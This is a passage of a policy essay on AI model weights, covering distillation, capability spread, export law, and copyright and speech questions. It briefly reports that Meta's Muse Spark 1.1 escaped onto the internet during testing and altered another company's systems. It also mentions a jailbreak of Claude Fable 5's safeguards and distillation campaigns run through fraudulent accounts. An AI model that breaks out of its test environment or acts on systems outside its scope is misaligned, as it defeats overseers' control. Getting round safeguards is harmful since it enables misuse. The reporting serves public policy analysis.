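The student models kept most of the teacher's skill at standard mathematics problems, even at a small fraction of its size, but lost much more on the hardest mathematics and on science. Epoch AI notes that distilled models tend to be worse at recalling knowledge, and that developers may have tuned them to particular tests. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this transfer, far fewer than the trillions used in pre-training.

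Distillation cannot replace reinforcement learning, because at that stage a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's answers. Lambert points out that generating these attempts takes most of the computing used in reinforcement learning. The student's developer has to supply that computing itself, and must also build the practice tasks and the programs that check the answers. Beren (2026), whose employer, Zyphra, also trains on other models' outputs, argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that the large improvements come from this stage and that distilled answers mainly give it a better starting point. Distilled answers are not strictly necessary even for that, since DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from a base model using reinforcement learning and no worked examples, though less efficiently.

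Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, so even that reduction would probably not close the gap.

### What Anthropic and the US government allege

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from distilling Claude, which means training another model on its outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said they bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' prompts with other customers' traffic. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax, one of the three developers, switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

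Later accusations involved much larger numbers. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports on a letter that Anthropic sent to two US senators in June. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) summarises Anthropic's findings from September.

| Anthropic's report | Accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
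| February 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba, from April 22 to June 5 | More than 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Five campaigns, the largest by Alibaba | Nearly 200 million, including 151 million by Alibaba |

The two figures for Alibaba may overlap. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, and outsiders can't check its logs. But only Anthropic can see this traffic, and it describes specific evidence, such as account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

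The number of exchanges does not measure how much a model improved. In February, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. He thought that was enough to improve a model meaningfully, because the Olmo 3 team had used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. If the exchanges in the September report were equally long, they would total 2 to 5 trillion tokens, so a judgment based on the February figures may understate what the later campaigns could achieve.

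The US government has claimed more than Anthropic's numbers show. On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that "Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation, but the reports of his posts give no figures for its effect on K3. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and added that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distillation in a joint advisory, calling it the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

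### Whether distillation explains Kimi K3

Lambert wrote in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* that if distillation from American models contributed to K3, it was "at most to a relatively small degree". Uren reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also doubted that distillation could explain away K3's performance. Ball's doubt is somewhat more credible because OpenAI would benefit from the opposite conclusion. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, called the results "impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

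The dates make it unlikely that Claude Fable 5's output produced most of K3's ability. Raschka dates Fable's release to June 9, 2026. Anthropic suspended the model soon afterwards for nearly three weeks, so it was available for only about 18 days before K3 appeared on July 16. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* concludes from this timing that Fable probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher, though it could help later models. MiniMax's quick switch in the earlier campaign shows that a developer can start collecting a new model's answers within a day, so Moonshot, K3's developer, could have used some of Fable's output late in training. Older Claude models are more plausible teachers, because Anthropic had already reported millions of exchanges with Moonshot by February.

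The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness at hacking is a sign of distillation. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of them and might match Claude at programming without learning to exploit software flaws. The scores also fit a simpler explanation, that Moonshot had not yet trained K3 much for hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro lends this some support, because it did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own hacking test, and Moonshot attributed the improvement to its training data and practice tasks.

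New defences against distillation may provide a better test. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99%. If distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, their next models should fall further behind, unless they find other models to distill. If Lambert and Beren are right, the lag should hardly change. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too soon after the new defences to show which prediction is right.

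### Algorithmic insights, staff and independent work

A rival can also catch up by learning how a model was made. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023 because of better algorithms. After t months, the compute needed is

original compute × (1/2)^(t/8)

so it falls to about 35% after one year and 4% after three. By this estimate, someone who knew the best methods of 2023 could have matched a model from 2020 with less than a twentieth of its compute.

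Followers can still fall behind the leaders under this estimate. Compute in leading training runs grows about fivefold per year, according to the same study. Combined with roughly threefold yearly gains from algorithms, this increases the leaders' effective compute about fifteenfold per year. A follower that learns every new method but has a fixed budget gains only the threefold improvement from algorithms.

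Insights are hard to keep secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an adversary could obtain them, and the 20 experts they consulted considered the human routes, such as casual talk and weak internal procedures, feasible even for attackers with few resources. Some of the most valuable insights, such as the central idea of the transformer architecture, are short enough to be explained in an overheard phone call. Outsiders can work out other ideas by using the product. Once OpenAI had released a model that reasoned at length before answering, other developers knew that this approach worked, and several had their own version within months.

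An insight gives its recipient less at first than a copy of the weights would, but possibly more later. A better training method produces no model until someone pays for a training run, but it can then improve every model they train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights strategically more valuable than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots follow instructions. Someone who had stolen it before publication could have used it to improve all their later models.

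Miles Brundage, a co-author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, accepts most of this and still recommends guarding the weights. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he argues that companies can't afford to protect most algorithmic secrets, but that these secrets matter only because they help someone produce better weights or use weights more effectively. Both take computing hardware, which governments can control to some extent. The argument is strong when the thief has few chips, but weaker when the thief is a state or a large company that can use the secrets to produce its own weights.

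Staff who change jobs take what they know with them, and Epoch AI gives the example of researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral. It doubts that this helps followers much on balance, because people also move the other way. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about $350,000 a year, at least 75% more than DeepSeek appears to, and most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there. Leading companies can also adopt improvements from research that followers publish.

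Followers also contribute their own ideas. Moonshot says that changes to Kimi K3's architecture, data and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2. Lambert notes that one of those changes builds on work that university researchers published in late 2024. Moonshot has only about 300 employees, but Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says its very talented team makes up for much of its shortage of chips, and that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. Lambert also thinks catching up is cheaper than leading, because a follower knows which results are possible.

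No one has measured how much each channel contributed to any particular model. Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison, the most systematic so far, ranks distillation as the most helpful channel for companies with little compute, ahead of copying methods and inventing better methods than the leaders. Kimi K3, which was released later, suggests that Epoch AI underrated the followers' own research. All the channels demand a great deal from the recipient.

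| Channel | What the recipient gets | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Examples of good answers | A base model, and compute for further training |
| Algorithmic insights and new staff | Better methods | Chips, data, engineers and a full training run |
| Independent development | The knowledge that a result is possible | The same, plus a method |
| Hosted access | Use of the model | The provider's continued permission |
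| Published weights | The model itself | Chips to run it, or a host |

### From a few developers to everyone else

People without large budgets can use distillation and better methods to build on published weights, but not to replace them. Some small groups have distilled models very cheaply, as the Stanford students did with Alpaca. But those students started from Meta's LLaMA, and without its weights they would have needed a base model of their own. Many algorithmic insights also have to be applied to a base model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that cheap methods for improving a finished model could let small teams or individuals strengthen "publicly available base models".

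A capability usually spreads in two stages. First, a few well-funded developers match a closed model through some mix of distillation, borrowed methods and their own research. Then one of them publishes its weights, and everyone else can use the capability without repeating the work.

Kimi K3 shows how different the two stages are. Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, needed a large amount of compute to build it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of the launch because it did not have enough computing capacity. While the weights were private, the company's chips limited how many people could use the model. Once Moonshot published the weights, other hosts could serve the model too. That same day, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced free software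 for running and further training it.

Other companies had already built on earlier Kimi models. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Cursor used one to help build its coding agent, and that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. Published weights can therefore make distillation easier, because nobody can block a developer from using a model that runs on the developer's own machines. Capabilities also reach ordinary computers over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models able to run on a gaming graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less before.

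This account supports the fifth premise in one respect. Published weights give a capability to people who can't train large models themselves, whereas distillation, insights and independent work give it to those who already can. Of the other routes, only hosted access comes close to doing what published weights do. It can reach more users than a download and may be enough for someone who just wants answers, but the provider can still monitor users and cut them off.

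A capability can also spread through weights other than the original developer's. Anthropic kept Fable 5.1 private, but a model with the same score on Raschka's index was available for download 64 days later. By that measure, Anthropic's decision delayed general access by about two months. The delay was probably longer for skills in which open-weight models lag further behind, such as hacking. UK AISI values this delay because it lets defenders with access to the best closed models find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Two months may be enough to fix a program that updates itself, but not to replace a hospital's old equipment.

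A single follower's decision may not matter much more. If Moonshot had never published Kimi K3.1 Pro, people could still have downloaded Ergo by December 3, leaving them 177 days behind the closed models instead of 93. Withholding K3.1 Pro would have set the public back by at most 84 days on that index. The delay would be longer only if all the developers near the front kept their weights private, and they have often changed their minds. Baidu began publishing weights after DeepSeek-R1's success, while Meta, long the best-known advocate of open models, was reportedly preparing a closed one in 2026. If all of them stopped publishing, capabilities would still pass between the few companies that can afford to train such models. Everyone else would have to use hosted models or wait until training became cheap enough.

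The premise also matters less to someone worried mainly about a rival government. A state that can pay for chips and engineers, or has a company like Moonshot within its borders, does not need anyone to publish weights. Chips, algorithmic insights and access to closed models' outputs may deserve more attention than release in that case. Publication matters most to those whose fears or hopes are about the many people and organisations that could never train such a model themselves.

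## How laws and courts define and treat weights

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have referred to model weights in their AI rules since 2023. A weights file is convenient to regulate because it is a single object that a developer either keeps private or publishes. But most of these rules weaken or stop applying once the developer publishes the weights, which is when the most people can run the model.

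### Four definitions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, defined a model weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs". California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models and took effect in January 2026, has a similar definition but adds that the parameter is "adjusted through training". "Helps determine" is accurate, since the architecture and the input also affect the outputs, but it is very broad. Under the executive order's wording, the thirteen numbers that improved a Qwen model's mathematics and Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion are all weights, so a law needs a second test to pick out the models that matter.

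The American rules use the amount of computation in training to determine which models they cover. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government who held the weights and how they were protected. The order did not limit publication of weights, which it said could bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", and it instructed the Commerce Department to study the matter. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

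In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule that created a new classification, 4E091. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. The second exemption follows the logic of marginal risk, because restricting a model's weights achieves little when a better model is freely available. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that these exemptions left most open-source development "outside the export control regime". The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

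The European Union's AI Act places fewer duties on developers of open models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its "parameters, including the weights", along with information about its architecture and use. The developer then need not write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations.

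SB 53 covers both open and closed models. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must include how they secure "unreleased model weights", a duty that ends when they publish the weights.

| Rule | Compute threshold | What changes when a developer publishes the weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
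| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Nothing directly, but the order began a study of such models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Export classification 4E091 | 10²⁶ operations | The licence requirement disappears | Rescinded in May 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk | Two documentation duties disappear, if the model is below the threshold and meets the other conditions | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
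| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Only the duty to secure unreleased weights disappears | In force since January 2026 |

The tenfold difference between the thresholds matters in practice. A common approximation for the compute used in pre-training is

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

For the largest Olmo 3 model, this comes to 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 10²⁴, well under both thresholds. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, but Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it trained on. If it used 33 trillion, as DeepSeek did for V4, the total would be about 2 × 10²⁵, which is twice the European threshold but a fifth of the American one. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, but one of the strongest open-weight models could still fall outside American rules intended for the most powerful systems.

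Biden's order led to the 2024 report by NTIA, part of the Commerce Department. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* weighs three options: restricting the availability of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommends the second and advises against restrictions "at this time", mainly because the evidence on marginal risk was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence, act on the results, and keep open the option of restricting certain classes of weights later.

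### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Export controls were first used to cut off access to an AI model in June 2026, in a case where no weights crossed a border. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for defence against hackers.

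Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened next and how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

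On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export, effective immediately. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This one covered access by any foreign national, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

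The letter's stated legal basis was a poor fit for the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreigners from all countries. The department also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

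The order ended in two steps. On June 26, the department let a list of American organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available again the next day. The department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose them, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

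Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that Amazon's report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also causes more refusals of harmless programming requests. The company had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, but if its tests are right, the order removed an ability that people could easily get elsewhere.

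### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export law covers sending controlled technology abroad and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". Fable 5's users received answers while the weights stayed on the provider's servers, so the legal dispute is about whether letting someone use a model counts as releasing it.

The Harvard essay argues that letting people use Fable probably does not count as a release under the export rules. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one, because neither reveals the underlying technology. The department has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Fable users send prompts and get replies, but never see the weights, architecture or source code.

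The department would probably argue that if a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers, a process called distillation, access to the answers may amount to access to the technology. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, though the work is slow and difficult. But the rules do not treat giving a foreign person object code as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make access to Fable's answers a deemed export.

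Rozenshtein raises another theory, that the model's answers are themselves controlled. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. Working instructions for such a tool might therefore qualify, and the user has clearly received them. But the June letter named the two models without identifying any particular answers or the controlled items they would help produce. Under this theory, a ban on all use would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

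Rozenshtein also notes that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The House would have had less reason to pass it if existing law clearly covered such use.

Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on June 23, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers, as MLex reported in *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. No court settled the question, so the government could try the same legal theory again.

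The Harvard essay's reading seems stronger, but it would leave a large gap in export law. The government could control who receives a closed model's weights but not who uses the model, even though a hosted model can give a foreign hacker most of the same help. Reddie sees the episode as part of a policy shift from controlling things, such as weights and chips, to controlling use. That shift makes companies responsible for checking customers and judging their intentions.

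### The August testing framework

In the same month as the Anthropic order, Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models before release. Developers can choose to give the government access to "covered frontier models" 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The executive order left officials to decide which models were covered.

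At a White House meeting on August 4, officials showed companies the resulting framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, which excludes open models. The framework also states that it does not restrict open models once they are public. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) confirmed the exemption in POLITICO's E&E News the next day.

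The exemption may not last. Officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. By August 13, the White House was reportedly preparing to add them (PYMNTS, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily check whether it did, because the government has kept the framework private. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

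Defenders of the exemption argue that a testing scheme cannot treat the two kinds of model alike. Fudan University researchers point out that a company such as OpenAI controls its weights, its interfaces and the timing of its releases, so the government can test its models early. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap* (2026) predicts that treating both kinds identically would produce paperwork without equal protection.

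This argument leaves out the period before release. Every open-weight model is closed until its developer publishes the weights, and British and American testers examined Kimi K3's hacking abilities during the eleven days when only Moonshot held its weights. Testing before publication is also more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights afterwards.

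MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during security testing through a testing company's error and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense for this plan to exempt version 1.2 from the testing that version 1.1 should undergo.

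A voluntary scheme has limited influence on foreign developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a person familiar with the discussions says that companies take part to stay on good terms with the US government, which Chinese companies have little reason to care about.

Within two months, the government switched off a hosted model that its developer could monitor and correct, then exempted published models, which nobody can withdraw. These policies are consistent if the aim is to act where action is easy, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that publishing a model is riskier than hosting it.

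### Weights as controlled technology

Export law applies more readily to weights than to hosted access. Rozenshtein calls weights "the actual technology item itself", and the Harvard essay acknowledges that giving someone the weights is probably a release. A company that sent a closed model's weights to a foreign data centre would be moving a specific, valuable object across a border, much as if it were shipping a machine.

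The classification still causes difficulties, including with staffing. If weights are controlled, a company may need a licence before a foreign researcher in its California office can work with them. Rozenshtein warns that this could bar some of the people needed to repair a model's safeguards and make it harder for American companies to recruit from abroad.

Another difficulty is whether weights are technology or software. Classification 4E091 placed them under technology (the "E" in the code) rather than software. But a weights file resembles object code in that a machine can run it but a person cannot read it, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion for object code should cover weights too. The counter-argument is that researchers can modify and study weights far more easily than ordinary object code, as they do when they fine-tune a model.

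The largest difficulty in applying export controls to weights is the exception for published material. Export rules generally do not cover information and software that anyone can obtain, so they usually stop applying to weights once a developer publishes them. A company may then need a licence to send its weights to one trusted foreign partner but not to publish them for everyone. Congress or the Commerce Department could narrow the exception, but an article in Just Security argues that this would destroy the core of open access, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model. The article also argues that export controls do little about domestic misuse.

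### Weights as protected speech

The exception for published material exists partly to protect free speech, and a law requiring a licence to publish weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. No American court has decided whether weights are speech, and the closest precedents concern ordinary computer code.

In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to post encryption software online. The law professor Peter Junger challenged the requirement, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held that source code is protected as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. It agreed that code is speech, but held that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

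People who regard weights as speech can point out that publishing a model, like publishing a paper, lets other researchers check a result, study the model's inner workings and build on the work. Developers also make choices in training about what a model should value and refuse, and the weights record those choices.

The opposing argument is that no person writes the weights or can read them. A programmer can learn an idea by reading Junger's source code, but can learn nothing from a page of Kimi K3's weights until a computer runs them. Under the approach in *Corley*, a court might accept that publishing weights has some expressive value and still uphold a restriction aimed at what the model can do, if the restriction did not go much further than necessary.

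Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but argues that any licensing system should include speech protections. The Supreme Court provided a model for these in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, when it held that a censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a court. The letter to Anthropic met none of these conditions. It took effect at once, and Anthropic said it contained no specific details of the security concern.

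A related debate is whether a model's output is speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that it is, and that the alternative, letting the government decide what answers an AI may give, is worse. Alexander Tsesis, a law professor at Florida State University, replies that language models lack the intention and reason behind human speech, according to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026). In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

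Even if Barthold is right, weights are not necessarily speech, since a law can protect a newspaper without protecting every machine that prints it. But the argument about output would also protect hosted models. Legion relied partly on a similar idea in its lawsuit. It argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which a law bars the president from using emergency economic powers to block.

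### Weights as copies of training works

If a model's weights contain other people's copyrighted work, a developer that publishes the weights is distributing copies of that work, and everyone who downloads them makes another copy. Two European courts reached opposite conclusions on whether weights contain such work, within a week of each other in November 2025.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training for lack of evidence that it had happened in Britain. It argued instead that the weights were an "infringing copy" of its photographs, which Stability had brought into the country by offering them for download. The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a file, can be an infringing copy. But it rejected the claim because it found that the model "does not store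 or reproduce" the photographs, although they had influenced the weights during training. In December, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT produced large parts of them in response to simple prompts. The regional court held that the lyrics were present in the model's weights, and that this counted as copying even though they existed only as probabilities spread across many numbers. OpenAI relied on an exception in EU law that lets companies copy works to analyse them, but the court held that the exception covers the analysis and not a lasting copy inside the model. OpenAI disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

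The technical findings are easier to reconcile than the rulings. The lyrics of a song might be 2,000 characters long, or 16,000 bits. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, storing them takes the capacity of about 4,400 weights, a tiny part of a model with 8 billion. Such a model has room for thousands of songs but only a small fraction of its training text. Weights can therefore contain some works and not others, so a court needs evidence about each work. The Munich court had seen the model output the lyrics, but the London case was not decided on comparable evidence about Getty's photographs.

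The US Copyright Office took a similar middle position in a May 2025 report, which concluded that weights may infringe copyright where the model has memorised substantial parts of a protected work.

This characterisation applies to unpublished weights too, since OpenAI lost over a model whose weights it keeps private. But it makes publication riskier for developers. A company that loses such a case can retrain a hosted model or filter its answers. If it has published the weights, it can stop distributing them, but a court order against the company won't delete the copies on other people's machines.

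### Enforcing a ban on published weights

A government would also struggle to enforce a ban on a published model. The technology writer Tony Peng, quoted by MacCarthy, argues that weights spread around the world "in minutes", so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. The House chairs who investigated Airbnb and DoorDash also found the use of published models hard to track.

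MacCarthy replies that a ban does not have to be perfect. Governments outlaw guns and child abuse images although some people still obtain them. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or use a model through a large cloud company, and US law can apply to both. A ban would drive a dangerous model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary users.

This reply works better for a model as large as Kimi K3, which most people can use only through a host, than for one that runs on a laptop. MacCarthy accepts that US law cannot easily reach foreign hosts and proposes cooperation with China, patterned on existing police work against child abuse images and online fraud. That would require China to agree about which models are dangerous.

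*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after weights are published, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Axios reports that the US government has considered several such measures against Chinese models.

| Where to act | Measure | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Test the model, and ban it if it fails (MacCarthy) | Foreign developers that do not cooperate |
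| Download sites | Remove the weights | Copies that people already have or share directly |
| American hosts | Allow them to run Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches (considered in 2025) | Private machines and foreign hosts |
| The developer | Put it on the Entity List, so that Americans need a licence to deal with it (considered) | Existing copies, and users in other countries |
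| Users | Issue an official warning against Chinese models (considered) | Anyone who ignores it |

Acting against hosts would affect the most people for the least effort, but customers who cannot afford their own chips would lose much of the benefit of publication. Liability could be almost as effective as a ban, since few companies would guarantee the security of a model they did not train. Only the first measure applies before the weights are published, and it works best for a government with power over the developer.

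The leading open-weight models come from China. If the Chinese government imposed the limits on foreign access that it has reportedly considered, it could end the supply of new Chinese weights more effectively than any American ban, though the versions already published would remain in use.

### Supporters and opponents of restrictions

In July 2026, after officials discussed limits on Chinese models, Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights. Most of the industry signed it. OpenAI and Google joined within days, but Anthropic did not, according to *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). Masnick, a critic of restrictions, accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban in name while wanting to outlaw whatever makes open models good. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing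 that they lower costs across many industries, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

Many of these companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open-weight models, software companies save money by using those models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Their arguments still need answers. One, published by Just Security, is that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model and will adapt an open one instead. On this argument, if the United States stopped its own developers from publishing, these users would turn to Chinese models, and China's progress would continue.

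Others see that dependence as a reason to worry about Chinese weights. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares them to the telecoms equipment Huawei sold around the world. China gives the weights away, sells the products and services around them, and gains influence over countries that come to rely on them. This is at least as good a reason to build American alternatives as it is to impose a ban. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that exempting open models from testing could itself give Chinese companies a "boost".

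Dean Ball of OpenAI has made an economic case against open-weight models, calling them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced systems. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that this case rests on a misunderstanding of how markets create value. It recommends a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools can spread widely, and an end to export controls that do not achieve their aims. It favors placing responsibility for misuse on the firms that provide access to models.

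MacCarthy, who wants the strictest rules among these writers, still calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea". He would require every developer to reduce its model's risks to an acceptable level and would ban only models that fail an assessment. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe models, provided it is based on a law with a fair and transparent process. Both positions are compatible with the option NTIA wanted to preserve in 2024, which was to restrict certain classes of weights if the evidence justified it. To use that option, a government would have to decide how much risk is unacceptable and test a model before its developer publishes the weights.
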